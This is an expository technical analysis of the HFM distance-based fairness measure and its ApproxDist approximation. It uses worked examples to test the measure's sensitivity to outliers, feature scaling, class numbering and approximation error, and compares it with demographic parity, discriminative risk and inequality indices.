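$$\text{HFM}=\frac{H_{\hat{Y}}}{H_Y}-1$$

For the six people it is 1.044/0.300 − 1 = 2.48, so the set distance grew by 248%. They interpret a positive score as bias the model adds to that in the data, a score of zero as no added bias, and a negative score as a reduction of the bias in the data. The lowest possible score is −1, which occurs when the model removes the distance entirely.

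The sign of HFM reflects the size of the distance, not which group benefits. Swapping the group names, or swapping 0 and 1 in all the outcomes, leaves the score unchanged. An analyst who finds a positive HFM still has to look at the predictions to learn which group they disadvantage.

A zero HFM is harder to interpret than the definition suggests, because it can occur even when the predictions change some people's nearest-neighbour distances. Suppose the model predicted B3 correctly but approved B2, whose label is unfavourable. It would then approve two people in each group, and B2's nearest-neighbour distance would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. But HFM would be zero, because A3 is still 0.3 away from anyone in B. A3 and B3 have the same label, so the 0.3 comes entirely from the difference in their features. Bian and Luo describe $H_Y$ as reflecting biases from the data and $H_{\hat{Y}}$ as reflecting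 those from the algorithm, but both distances also include ordinary differences between the people in the two groups.

The outcomes alone determine the distance when the same combinations of features occur in both groups. A positive $H_Y$ then means that two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute have different labels. Exact matches may be rare in real data with many features.

The denominator, $H_Y$, is zero only if the two groups contain exactly the same points, and Bian and Luo call such a dataset perfectly unbiased. If $H_{\hat{Y}}$ is also zero, they treat 0/0 as 1, so HFM is 0. If $H_{\hat{Y}}$ is positive, HFM is infinite, because the model has given different outputs to people whose records match.

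However, "perfectly unbiased" is too strong, because a set does not record how many people are at each point. Suppose all applicants have the same features, and each group includes some with favourable labels and some without. Then $H_Y$ is zero, whether the favourable labels went to half of each group or to 90% of one and 10% of the other.

Bian and Luo first circulated the measure in a 2024 preprint, *Does Machine Bring in Extra Bias in Learning? Approximating Fairness in Models Promptly*. The version accepted in June 2026 has a new title but the same ratio formula. Both versions conclude that the measure is valid and effective, but the later one adds that HFM may not reveal discrimination already in the data, because it covers only the bias that learning introduces. Bian and Luo advise using it alongside other fairness measures, since a score of zero can't establish that a model is fair.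 They also report getting many zeros and some negative values in practice, and leave open how to interpret them.

### Several groups and several attributes

The ratio formula covers one attribute with two values. Bian, Luo and Xu (2024), in *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes*, extended it to attributes with more values, such as race, and to several attributes at once. For each person they find the nearest neighbour among everyone outside that person's own group. Write $r_i(a)$ for person $i$'s distance when attribute $a$ defines the groups. Within an attribute, they take either the largest distance or the mean over all $n$ people:

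$$H(a)=\max_i r_i(a), \qquad M(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(a)$$

Across $n_a$ attributes, they then take the largest of the maximum distances, or the mean of the average distances:

$$H=\max_a H(a), \qquad M=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_a M(a)$$

Each quantity has one value with labels and another with predictions. The two scores are the logarithms of the ratios:

$$\text{maximum HFM}=\log\frac{H_{\hat{Y}}}{H_Y}, \qquad \text{average HFM}=\log\frac{M_{\hat{Y}}}{M_Y}$$

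With natural logs, the six people give a maximum HFM of ln(1.044/0.300) = 1.25 and an average HFM of ln(0.508/0.167) = 1.11. ApproxBias' *Methodology*, which documents the authors' software, lists both measures and the ratio form, which it calls the "previous" HFM. For a single attribute with two values, the maximum HFM is the log of 1 plus the ratio form, so the two always have the same sign. The log has the advantage of symmetry. A model that doubles the distance scores 0.69 and one that halves it scores −0.69, whereas the ratio form gives 1 and −0.5.

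Bian and colleagues write "log" without a base, but their results fit base 10. In one test, the mean ratio score is −0.0414 and the mean log score is −0.0185, whereas natural logs would have given a mean log score of about −0.042. In base 10, the maximum and average HFM for the six people are 0.54 and 0.48. Scores from different sources are directly comparable only if they use the same base, because natural logs give values about 2.3 times as large as base 10.

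Searching among everyone outside a person's own group can also conceal unequal treatment. For example, a model might refuse a white man and a Black woman but approve a white woman and a Black man, even though all four have identical features and favourable labels. Each racial group and each sex then contains one approval and one refusal, so everyone has an exact match in the other group. All the distances are zero, and so are both scores under the convention for 0/0.

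Treating the four combinations of race and sex as four values of one attribute doesn't help, because the white man and the Black woman are then in different groups and match each other. Differential fairness compares every pair of groups, so $\epsilon$ is infinite for the same decisions unless the analyst smooths the counts.

The average also weights each person equally, so large groups affect it more than small ones. In the version of the Adult census data that Bian and colleagues used, 25,933 of the 30,162 people belong to the privileged racial group, so they account for 86% of the terms in the average distance for race. A change confined to the other 14% can still raise the average substantially if most distances were already small. If the distances for half of that 14% rose from 0.01 to 1 while all others stayed at 0.01, the average would rise about eightfold.

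### Outliers

Bian and colleagues describe the maximum distance as stricter but more sensitive to noise, and the average as more resilient. To see how large the difference can be, suppose group A in the example also includes someone with a feature value of −1.0 and an outcome of 0 in both the labels and the predictions. The nearest person in B is B1, at 0.2, so the added person is 1.2 away from B in both calculations.

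| | Largest distance with labels | Largest distance with predictions | Maximum HFM | Mean distance with labels | Mean distance with predictions | Average HFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six people | 0.300 | 1.044 | 1.25 | 0.167 | 0.508 | 1.11 |
| With the outlier | 1.200 | 1.200 | 0 | 0.314 | 0.607 | 0.66 |

The model treats the original six people as before, but the maximum HFM falls from 1.25 to 0. The average HFM also falls, because the outlier adds 1.2 to both sums. With 1,000 copies of each original person and only one outlier, the average HFM would be 1.11 again, but the maximum HFM would remain 0 however many other people were added.

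A single person can also raise the maximum HFM. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one person from A and one from B who are 0.1 apart and have the same label. The pairs are so far apart that everyone's nearest neighbour is always the other member of their pair. If the model changes one person's outcome, the distance within that pair rises to 1.005. The maximum HFM is then ln(1.005/0.1) = 2.31, almost twice the score in the six-person example, although the model got 1,999 of 2,000 people right. The average HFM is 0.01.

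Bian and Luo acknowledge that the ratio form is highly sensitive to the particular records that determine it. This is a greater weakness than differential fairness's reliance on the worst case. Differential fairness takes a maximum over groups, whose rates usually summarise many people, so one unusual record matters little unless its group is small. HFM takes its maximum over individuals, and the person who determines the distance with labels may not be the one who determines it with predictions. In that case, the ratio compares the situations of two different people.

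The average HFM is therefore better for estimating the overall bias the model added. The maximum is useful mainly for finding cases to inspect. Listing both distances for each person, as in the table of six people, shows whether a whole group shifted or a single record determined the score.

### Combining attributes

Taking the maximum a second time, across attributes, can also hide added bias. Suppose that when sex defines the groups, every person's nearest-neighbour distance is 1.0 with both labels and predictions. When race defines the groups, every distance rises from 0.2 with labels to 0.8 with predictions. Everyone has the same distance for a given attribute, so the maximum and average within each attribute are equal. The maximum across attributes stays at 1.0, which hides the increase for race.

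| | With labels | With predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Race alone | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Both, maximum HFM | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both, average HFM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The distance for race quadrupled, but the maximum HFM is zero because the distance for sex was larger to begin with. The average HFM rises, but it is well below the score for race alone and below 0.69, the mean of the two separate scores. Bian and colleagues average the distances before they take the ratio, so the attribute with the larger distances has more influence on the result.

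The maximum HFM can even have the wrong sign for one of the attributes. If the distance for sex fell from 1.0 to 0.5 while the distance for race rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the overall maximum would go from 1.0, set by sex, to 0.8, set by race. The maximum HFM would be −0.22, which would usually be interpreted to mean that the model reduced the bias. The average HFM would be 0.08. Reporting each attribute separately avoids the problem, and Bian and colleagues do this in their experiments alongside the combined scores.

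### The scale and number of the features

Both versions of HFM add squared differences in features to a squared difference in outcomes. The result therefore depends on how large the features are relative to the outcomes, which may just reflect the choice of units. The table below gives the scores for the original six people after multiplying the feature by a constant and leaving the labels and predictions unchanged.

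| Feature multiplied by | Maximum HFM | Average HFM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.51 | 3.04 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The same decisions about the same people can thus produce a score of 3.51 or 0.05. Bian and Luo note that any two distances derived from norms, a standard family of ways to measure length, are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. The distances in the table are all equivalent in this sense, but the ratio between two equivalent distances can still vary within constant bounds.

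Bian and colleagues adopt the usual solution, which is to rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. The score then doesn't depend on whether income is in dollars or thousands of dollars. But each feature's scale now depends on its lowest and highest values in the data, so one extreme value can squeeze everyone else's into a narrow part of the range.

In the example with the outlier at −1.0, rescaling the seven people raises the maximum HFM from 0 to 0.47 and the average from 0.66 to 1.01. The outlier no longer hides the changed prediction, because on a single rescaled feature nobody can be more than 1 away from a person with the same outcome. With two features the limit is $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, and an outlier can again dominate the maximum.

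Adding features has an effect similar to enlarging them. Including 25 copies of the one feature multiplies every feature distance by $\sqrt{25}=5$ and gives the scores in the third row of the table. Real features are not copies of one another, but each one that differs between people adds to the distance between them, while the outcome remains a single column.

Preprocessing can greatly increase the number of columns. In the ProPublica records on reoffending, 10 features became 401 columns. If each category gets its own column of zeros and ones, two people in different categories differ in two columns and are 1.41 apart. A difference in occupation would then count for more than the difference between a favourable and an unfavourable prediction.

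It is possible to calculate how much room this leaves for the score to move. Let $\delta$ be the set distance using the features alone, and let the outcomes be 0 or 1. Adding the outcome can't bring anyone closer to the other group, so the set distance is at least $\delta$. And the neighbour who is nearest on the features can differ in outcome by at most 1, so the set distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta^2+1}$. The same limits apply to labels and predictions, and hence

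$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\delta^2}\right)\ \le\ \text{maximum HFM}\ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\delta^2}\right)$$

For the original six people $\delta$ is 0.3 and the upper limit is 1.25, which the model reached by changing a single prediction. On larger datasets the range is much narrower. Bian, Luo and Xu's 2024 workshop poster *Does Machine Bring in Extra Bias in Learning?*, which has the same main title as the preprint, plots set distances of roughly 1 to 4. If the distance with labels is 4 and the outcomes are 0 or 1, the distance with predictions can't exceed $\sqrt{17}=4.12$, so the maximum HFM is at most 0.03 for any model. If the distance with labels is 1, the limit is 0.35. A score near zero on a dataset with many features may therefore reflect the number of columns more than the model's behaviour.

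Dropping the sensitive attribute from the coordinates doesn't remove features that stand in for it, such as ZIP codes. Suppose the original six people had a second feature that was 0 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B. With the same labels and predictions as before, the maximum HFM would fall from 1.25 to 0.33 and the average HFM from 1.11 to 0.14. The added feature increases the distance between the groups in both calculations, which brings the ratio closer to 1. HFM is therefore less sensitive to added bias in datasets where a model can most easily infer group membership.

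All of this arises because individual fairness depends on the choice of distance. The Euclidean distance weights every column equally, relevant to the task or not. An analyst could instead choose the features and weights deliberately and report results for several reasonable choices. A conclusion that holds for only one of these choices would be weak evidence about the model.

Bian and colleagues also explored a version for more complex data, such as images. For the distance with predictions, they replaced the original features with the numbers that a neural network computes just before its output, but they kept the original features for the distance with labels. They tried this on their existing datasets, using a small network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units.

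The two distances then belong to different spaces, and their ratio depends on the network's internal scale. For example, multiplying the weights and biases of the last hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights of the output layer by 10 would leave every prediction unchanged in the kind of network they used. But distances between the internal representations would be ten times as large, so the score would rise. Using the same representation for both distances would at least remove this mismatch.

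### Numbered classes

Coding two possible outcomes as 0 and 1 gives the same distances as coding them as 1 and 2, because the distance depends only on the gap between the codes. Coding them as −1 and 1, as some software does, doubles the gap. For the original six people, this raises the maximum HFM from 1.25 to 1.91 and the average from 1.11 to 1.61.

With three or more outcomes, the order of the codes also matters. Bian and colleagues describe HFM as suitable for tasks with more than two classes, which they number from 1. The sample code in ApproxBias' *Getting started* converts the label or prediction to an ordinary number and places it beside the features. Class 1 is therefore twice as far from class 3 as from class 2, even if the numbers only serve to name the classes.

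Suppose a man and a woman have identical features. The records list him as an engineer and her as a nurse, and the model predicts that he is an engineer and she is a teacher. With only one person in each group, the maximum and average HFM are equal.

| Numbering of the classes | Distance with labels | Distance with predictions | HFM (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1, nurse 2, teacher 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
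| Nurse 1, engineer 2, teacher 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Engineer 1, teacher 2, nurse 3 | 2 | 1 | −0.69 |

By this score, the model adds bias, leaves it unchanged or reduces it, depending on how the classes are arbitrarily numbered. Neither the average version nor a larger dataset fixes this, because the error is in the distance between outcomes. It is better to give each class its own column of zeros and ones and divide those columns by $\sqrt{2}$. Any two different classes are then exactly 1 apart, and the score in the example is 0 under every numbering.

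Numbers are appropriate when the classes have a real order, as with the 0, 1 and 2 points on the California Science Test. Even then, coding them in a single numeric column gives the step from 0 to 1 the same weight as the step from 1 to 2. An analyst who disagrees has to choose different spacing before calculating the distances.

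## Computing the distance between groups on large datasets

HFM depends on each person's nearest neighbour in the other group. The direct way to find those neighbours is to compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. In the income data (the 30,162 Adult census records that Bian and colleagues use), comparing the privileged racial group with everyone else takes 25,933 × 4,229, or about 110 million, distance calculations. Comparing men with women takes 199 million. Each calculation combines nearly 100 columns, and the analyst must do the full set twice, once with labels and once with predictions. The number of calculations grows quadratically, so doubling the size of both groups quadruples it.

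Sheehy and Sheth (2022) note that an exact algorithm can't avoid quadratic running time if it can only look up distances. A faster exact algorithm has to use the coordinates, which works well in two dimensions but is difficult with many columns. *Approximating the Directed Hausdorff Distance* (2025) presents an approximation whose error the user can set in advance. After preprocessing, its running time is proportional to the number of points but grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

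EarlyBreak, an exact algorithm from 2015, takes the points in random order and stops checking a point as soon as it can't affect the maximum, as Fu, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *ProHD*. Suppose it has found someone whose nearest neighbour is 0.3 away. If the first candidate it tries for the next person is 0.1 away, that person can't raise the maximum, and the algorithm moves on. This often saves a lot of work, but the worst case is still quadratic. EarlyBreak also can't compute the average distance, which requires everyone's true nearest neighbour.

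### ApproxDist

Bian and colleagues propose an approximation called ApproxDist. It relies on the fact that projecting points onto a line can't move them further apart. Two people who are similar in every column therefore land close together on the line, although very different people may land close together too. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for the outcome and for each feature, so that the absolute values add up to 1. A person's position on the line is the weighted sum of their outcome and features.
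2. Sort everyone by position.
3. For each person, take up to $m_2$ of the closest members of the other group on each side, calculate their full distances using all the columns, and keep the smallest.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the estimate for this projection.
5. Repeat the process $m_1$ times with new weights, and return the smallest estimate.

After ApproxDist draws the weights, a subroutine called AcceleDist calculates the positions and carries out steps 2 to 4. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ fixed, the running time grows in proportion to $n\log n$, the time it takes to sort $n$ people.

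The table shows the first four steps for the six people from the earlier example, using their labels and $m_2=1$. The first projection weights the label and the feature by 0.5 each. The second weights the label by 0.3 and the feature by −0.7.

| Person | Feature | Label | First position | Distance found | Second position | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.100 | −0.07 | 1.118 |
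| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.100 | −0.05 | 0.100 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.300 | −0.33 | 1.118 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | −0.14 | 0.100 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.300 | −0.28 | 0.300 |
| B3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.100 | −0.12 | 0.300 |
| Largest | | | | 0.300 | | 1.118 |

With the first projection, the algorithm finds every distance correctly. In the second, A3 lands at the end of the line next to B2, who has the opposite label. The algorithm checks only B2 and misses B3, who is 0.3 away. The second estimate is nearly four times the true set distance, but ApproxDist returns the smaller estimate, which is correct.

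Every estimate is an upper bound on the true value. Step 3 computes exact distances to only some members of the other group, so it can miss the nearest one but can't produce a distance below the true minimum. Because no person's distance is too small, the maximum and the mean can't be too small either. ApproxDist therefore returns the smallest estimate instead of averaging them.

ApproxDist finds the exact maximum only if, in at least one projection, nobody's computed distance exceeds the true set distance. The program could relax this requirement by keeping each person's smallest distance across all the projections and taking the maximum only at the end. The result would still be an upper bound, at least as close to the true distance as before, and would need no extra distance calculations.

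An analyst can also check the maximum with little computation by comparing the person with the largest figure against everyone in the other group. That person's true distance is a lower bound on the set distance, so if it equals the estimate, the estimate is exact. For the second projection, checking A3 gives 0.3, so the analyst knows only that the set distance is between 0.3 and 1.118.

### Errors in the ratio

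HFM divides one estimate by another, so it can err in either direction. Overestimating the distance with predictions raises the score, and overestimating the distance with labels lowers it. The sample code in ApproxBias estimates the two distances in separate calls, so their errors may not cancel.

Using the same weights for both distances wouldn't solve the problem. With the predictions in place of the labels, the second projection gives 1.044, which happens to be the exact distance. The estimated HFM is then ln(1.044/1.118) = −0.07, which would mean that the model slightly reduced the distance between the groups. The true score is 1.25, meaning that the model more than tripled it.

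Small errors matter too, because scores on real data are often close to zero. Overestimating one distance by 1% shifts the base-10 log score by 0.0043. Bian and colleagues calculated exact scores for LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, on nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. In six of the nine, the mean maximum HFM was closer to zero than 0.0043.

A guaranteed underestimate of each distance, combined with ApproxDist's overestimate, would put limits on the score. Fu and colleagues say that their algorithm, ProHD, never overestimates. It projects the points onto the line between the two groups' centres and onto the directions of greatest variation, keeps only the points at the ends, and calculates the set distance between those. However, their proof concerns distances along the lines, while ProHD calculates full distances between the points it keeps, so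 it could overestimate if it discards a point's nearest neighbour.

For example, let group A have points at (−10, 0), (10, 1) and (9.9, −1), and group B at (−10, 0), (10, −1) and (9.9, 1). The true set distance is 0.1. If ProHD keeps one point at each end, then at the right end it keeps (10, 1) from A and (10, −1) from B but discards the point closest to each, so it returns 2.

### Several attributes

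ExtendDist handles several sensitive attributes by running ApproxDist once for each and combining the results as needed for the maximum and average HFM. In this version of ApproxDist, Bian and colleagues draw two perpendicular directions in each repetition and keep the smaller estimate. Making the directions perpendicular prevents the second from nearly duplicating the first, which could happen if they were drawn independently.

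The change roughly doubles the work and probably gains little when there are many columns, because two random directions are then almost perpendicular anyway. In the authors' comparison, the original version's estimates correlated slightly better with the exact distances, and it ran in about the same time or less.

### How often a projection misleads

ApproxDist fails when people who are far away land closer than the true nearest neighbour. A lemma by Bian and colleagues limits how often this happens for any two candidates. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the vectors from one person to a nearer and a further candidate, with lengths $r_1\le r_2$ and an angle $\phi$ between them. On a line in a random direction, the probability $P$ that the nearer candidate lands at least as far away as the further one satisfies

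$$\frac{\sin\phi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{r_1}{r_2}\ \le\ P\ \le\ \frac{r_1/r_2}{\sqrt{1+(r_1/r_2)^2}}$$

The proof is geometric. The order reverses when the line's direction falls between two planes, one perpendicular to $v_2-v_1$ and the other to $v_2+v_1$, so $P$ is the angle between the planes divided by $\pi$. If one candidate is ten times as far away as the other, $P$ is at most 0.0995, and it is 0.063 when the two vectors are at right angles.

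That applies to a single comparison, but each person has thousands of candidates. In the income data, someone in the privileged racial group has 4,229. If one of them were close and the other 4,228 were ten times as far away, at right angles to the first, an average of about 270 would land closer than the first. With $m_2=9$, ApproxDist checks at most 18 people and would usually miss the nearest. Missing the nearest person matters little if other neighbours are almost as close, so the result depends on how the data are spread out.

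### The probability guarantee

Bian and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming that the data are evenly spread through a space of $k+1$ dimensions. ApproxDist's estimate is then at most $\alpha$ times the true set distance with probability at least

$$1-\left[\frac{\pi\mu\,(R-\alpha)}{m_2V}\right]^{m_1},\qquad\text{where } R=(1+n/\mu)^{1/(k+1)}$$

$R$ is roughly how far the data extend from one person, in multiples of the true set distance. $V$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that space. The density $\mu$ is the number of people in a ball whose radius is the true set distance.

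This guarantee is weak even in favourable conditions. For 1,000 people in three dimensions, with $\mu=1$, $m_1=25$ and $m_2=6$, the estimate is at most three times the true distance with a probability of at least 96%. For $\alpha=2$, the formula's lower bound on the probability is just below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

With many columns the formula is even less useful, because $V$ shrinks rapidly as dimensions are added. In 99 dimensions, roughly as many as the income data has, $V$ is about $10^{-39}$. If $\mu=1$, the formula then gives a negative number for any $\alpha$ below about 1.11. Above 1.11, any candidate meets the guarantee, because under the even-density assumption nobody is further away than that.

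The authors justify their settings with a simplified failure probability of $c\cdot10^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda=m_1\left(\log_{10}m_2-\frac{\log_{10}n}{k+1}\right)$. For the income data, $\lambda$ is about 23, which suggests that success is nearly certain. But $c$ includes a factor of $(1/V)^{m_1}$, which outweighs $10^{-\lambda}$ unless $\mu$ is extremely small.

In the version accepted in 2026, Bian and colleagues concede that the even-density assumption is strong, that nobody can verify it directly on real data, and that clusters or uneven densities can make the bound "loose or even vacuous". They point out that ApproxDist still returns an upper bound, and argue that clustering often helps it by putting true neighbours among the candidates. This is plausible for people inside a cluster, but isolated people usually determine the maximum, and a large, distant cluster may land between such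 a person and their nearest neighbour. The case for ApproxDist therefore depends on experiments.

### Tests against exact computation

The experiments used five datasets, with $m_1=25$ and $m_2$ equal to $2\log_{10}n$ rounded up. The value 25 was an arbitrary compromise between speed and accuracy. The table compares the number of pairs in each full dataset with the maximum number of distances the original ApproxDist would calculate under these settings.

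| Dataset and attribute | People | $m_2$ | Pairs | Distances in ApproxDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci (firefighters' promotion exams), race | 118 | 5 | 3,400 | 29,500 |
| German credit, sex | 1,000 | 6 | 213,900 | 300,000 |
| ProPublica violent reoffending, sex | 4,010 | 8 | 2.7 million | 1.6 million |
| ProPublica reoffending, sex | 6,167 | 8 | 5.9 million | 2.5 million |
| Income, race | 30,162 | 9 | 110 million | 13.6 million |

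The tests measured distances on the held-out fifth of each dataset. This cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 25 but ApproxDist's work by a factor of only a little more than five. By this count, ApproxDist would still save work only on the income data, where it would compute about 2.4 million distances instead of 4.4 million. Bian and colleagues likewise found that ApproxDist saved the most time on large datasets such as Income, and that direct computation was adequate on small ones.

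On their 2024 workshop poster, Bian and colleagues report correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between estimated and exact distances. But a high correlation is easy to obtain when the distances range from about 1 to 4, and it would be perfect even if every estimate were 20% too high. HFM depends on much smaller differences, those between two distances on the same data. The poster plots relative errors on axes that reach 0.4 or more, so some estimates were probably far more than 1% too high. In later tests, they found that increasing $m_2$ brought the estimates closer to the exact values, while increasing $m_1$ had less effect on accuracy and added more to the running time.

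They also compared ApproxDist with EarlyBreak, one attribute at a time. Both gave values close to the exact distances, and ApproxDist was usually faster. The speed advantage over exact computation is less consistent. The poster's time axes extend to 1,200 seconds for the approximations but only about 150 for exact computation, which suggests that some approximate runs were much slower than the exact ones.

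Bian and colleagues say a major limitation is that running time rises sharply when an attribute has many values. The two ProPublica datasets sometimes took as long as the income data, or longer, despite having far fewer people. They attribute this to race having six values in the ProPublica data and five in the income data, and they ran ExtendDist on three processor cores to compensate. However, one extra value seems too small a change to explain the running times, because ApproxDist sorts everyone together regardless of the number of groups. The number of columns is a more likely cause. After preprocessing, the larger ProPublica dataset has 401 columns and the income data has 98, so the two tables are similar in size, with 2.5 million and 3.0 million numbers respectively.

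Exact computation is also faster than its quadratic scaling suggests. Fu and colleagues tested three exact methods, including EarlyBreak, on physics data with 28 columns, using a machine with 64 processor cores. The methods took from about 10 seconds on the smaller sets of over 100,000 points to more than 300 seconds on two million. The fastest was a plain comparison of all pairs using Faiss, a software library optimised for such searches. It finds every point's nearest neighbour, so it can give the average distance as well as the maximum. For a dataset the size of the income data, an analyst can therefore calculate HFM exactly and avoid the risk of getting the sign wrong.

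## How the distance-based measure relates to disparity in predictions

Even an exact HFM score doesn't measure how much a model has changed the gap between two groups' approval rates. Bian and Luo argue that HFM covers group fairness as well as individual fairness, because it calculates the distance between groups from distances between individuals. But a model can widen the gap in approval rates without changing HFM, and HFM can also change when the gap doesn't. The two examples below are invented.

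### A wider gap with the same HFM

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each group and knows only whether each one owns a home. Group A has 90 homeowners and group B has 10. In both groups, 70% of homeowners and 30% of the others have favourable labels. The model approves every homeowner and refuses everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners with favourable labels | 63 | 7 |
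| Homeowners with unfavourable labels | 27 | 3 |
| Others with favourable labels | 3 | 27 |
| Others with unfavourable labels | 7 | 63 |
| All favourable labels | 66 | 34 |
| All favourable predictions | 90 | 10 |

The disparity rises from 0.32 in the labels to 0.80 in the predictions, because the model approves all homeowners, 70% of whom have favourable labels, and refuses all non-owners, 30% of whom do. But all four combinations of home ownership and label occur in both groups, so everyone has an exact match in the other group. Everyone also has an exact match when predictions replace labels, because both groups contain approved homeowners and refused non-owners, the only two combinations left. The distances are therefore all zero with both labels and predictions, and the maximum and average HFM are zero under the convention for 0/0.

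The result doesn't depend on that convention. Suppose a second feature is 0.1 for one homeowner in A with a favourable label and 0 for everyone else. That person is 0.1 away from group B whether we use labels or predictions, and everyone else still has an exact match. Both ratios are now 0.1/0.1, or the equivalent ratio of averages, so both scores are exactly zero.

### A larger HFM with the same gap

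In the second example, each group has two people, each described by a feature and an outcome. Group A has (0, 0) and (1, 1), and group B has (0.1, 0) and (0.9, 1). The model reproduces the labels in A but swaps the two outcomes in B, which then has (0.1, 1) and (0.9, 0).

One person in each group has a favourable outcome both before and after the swap, so the disparity is zero in both the labels and the predictions. With the labels, each person's nearest neighbour in the other group is 0.1 away. With the predictions, the person in the other group with similar features has the opposite outcome and is 1.005 away, so the nearest neighbour is now the person at the other end of the scale, 0.9 away. Every distance is nine times as large, so the maximum and average HFM are both ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

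Demographic parity depends on how many people in each group receive a favourable prediction, while HFM depends on which combinations of features and outcomes occur in each group. In the first example, the 90 approved applicants in A can all share the same few matches in B, so B having only ten approvals doesn't affect HFM. The average version does count how many people are far from the other group, but not how many matches each person has. In the second example, the person with the low feature value gets a favourable prediction in B and an unfavourable one in A, which is a real fault that affects HFM but not demographic parity.

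### Discriminative risk, generalised entropy and the Theil index

The experiments on HFM compare it with three measures that are not gaps in rates. The first is discriminative risk, which Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, defines as the share of people whose prediction changes when the analyst alters their sensitive attribute and leaves their other features alone:

$$\text{DR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i,a_i)\ne f(x_i,\tilde a_i)\right]$$

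Here $x_i$ stands for the other features, $a_i$ for the sensitive attribute and $\tilde a_i$ for its altered value. The altered value is the privileged group for a member of a disadvantaged group, and one of the other groups, chosen at random, for a member of the privileged group.

*FairSHAP* (2025), a method for improving fairness by modifying training data, treats a high discriminative risk as a sign that predictions are too sensitive to the attribute. Bian calls a value of zero necessary but not sufficient for fairness. If developers delete the sensitive column, the risk is zero even if the model uses ZIP codes as a proxy for it. Discriminative risk also has no baseline, so it can't distinguish a dependence the model learned from biased labels from one that training added.

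Generalised entropy is a family of indices that economists use to measure inequality of income. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply it to the benefit each person gets from a model's decision, which they define as

$$b_i=\hat y_i-y_i+1$$

A false positive has a benefit of 2, a correct prediction 1 and a false negative 0. With $\mu$ as the mean benefit and $\alpha$ as a constant other than 0 or 1, the index is

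$$E_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{b_1^{\alpha}+\dots+b_n^{\alpha}}{n\,\mu^{\alpha}}-1\right)$$

The Theil index is the version for $\alpha=1$, which needs its own formula:

$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{b_i}{\mu}\ln\frac{b_i}{\mu}$$

People with zero benefit contribute nothing to this sum.

*Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) describes an index of zero as perfect fairness. With these benefits, the index is zero only if everyone has the same benefit, which in a dataset with both kinds of label means the model makes no errors. The index therefore measures errors of any kind, regardless of who bears them. The loan model with 200 applicants makes 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, which gives $E_2=0.10$. If those errors fell equally on the two groups, the index would still be 0.10, but the added disparity would drop from 0.20 to zero.

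Speicher and colleagues get information about groups by splitting the index into two parts. The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone received their group's mean benefit, and the within-group part is the rest. A group's mean benefit is 1 plus its rate of favourable predictions minus its rate of favourable labels, so

$$\mu_A-\mu_B=D_{\hat Y}-D_Y$$

The right-hand side is the added bias as measured by subtraction, the first and simplest measure. For two groups of equal size and $\alpha=2$, the between-group part equals the square of the added bias divided by $8\mu^2$. In the loan example it is 0.04/8 = 0.005, a twentieth of the total. Speicher and colleagues found a similar imbalance in COMPAS data when they varied the threshold of a logistic regression. The overall index reached about 0.6, but the between-group part never rose above about 0.01.

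The two constructed examples show how differently these measures respond. The table's entries for the second example are for a model assumed to approve people with high feature values in A and low feature values in B.

| | Homeowners example | Swapped outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Label disparity | 0.32 | 0 |
| Prediction disparity | 0.80 | 0 |
| Maximum and average HFM | 0 | 2.20 |
| Discriminative risk | 0 | 1 |
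| Generalised entropy ($\alpha=2$) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Between-group part | 0.029 | 0 |
| Theil index | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Only prediction disparity and the between-group part single out the first model as unfair to a group. Discriminative risk is zero for that model because the model uses only a feature that differs greatly between the groups, not group membership itself.

### Scores on five datasets

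Bian and Luo tested HFM on the same five datasets as ApproxDist, and Bian and colleagues used the same datasets for the maximum and average versions. Two of the datasets, both from ProPublica, consist of COMPAS records. The main learning algorithms were bagging, AdaBoost, LightGBM, FairGBM and AdaFair, all of which combine many simple models. FairGBM and AdaFair are also designed to reduce unfairness during training.

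The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each tested on a different fifth of the data after training on the rest. The table gives mean scores for LightGBM. F1 combines the share of positive cases that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and it is near zero if either share is. The HFM scores use base-10 logs.

| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy | F1 | Prediction disparity | Discriminative risk | Maximum HFM | Average HFM |
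|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 83.4% | 51.7% | 0.040 | 0.154 | −0.019 | −0.017 |
| Income, sex | 83.4% | 51.7% | 0.089 | 0.154 | −0.003 | −0.007 |
| COMPAS reoffending, sex | 70.1% | 63.0% | 0.186 | 0.360 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
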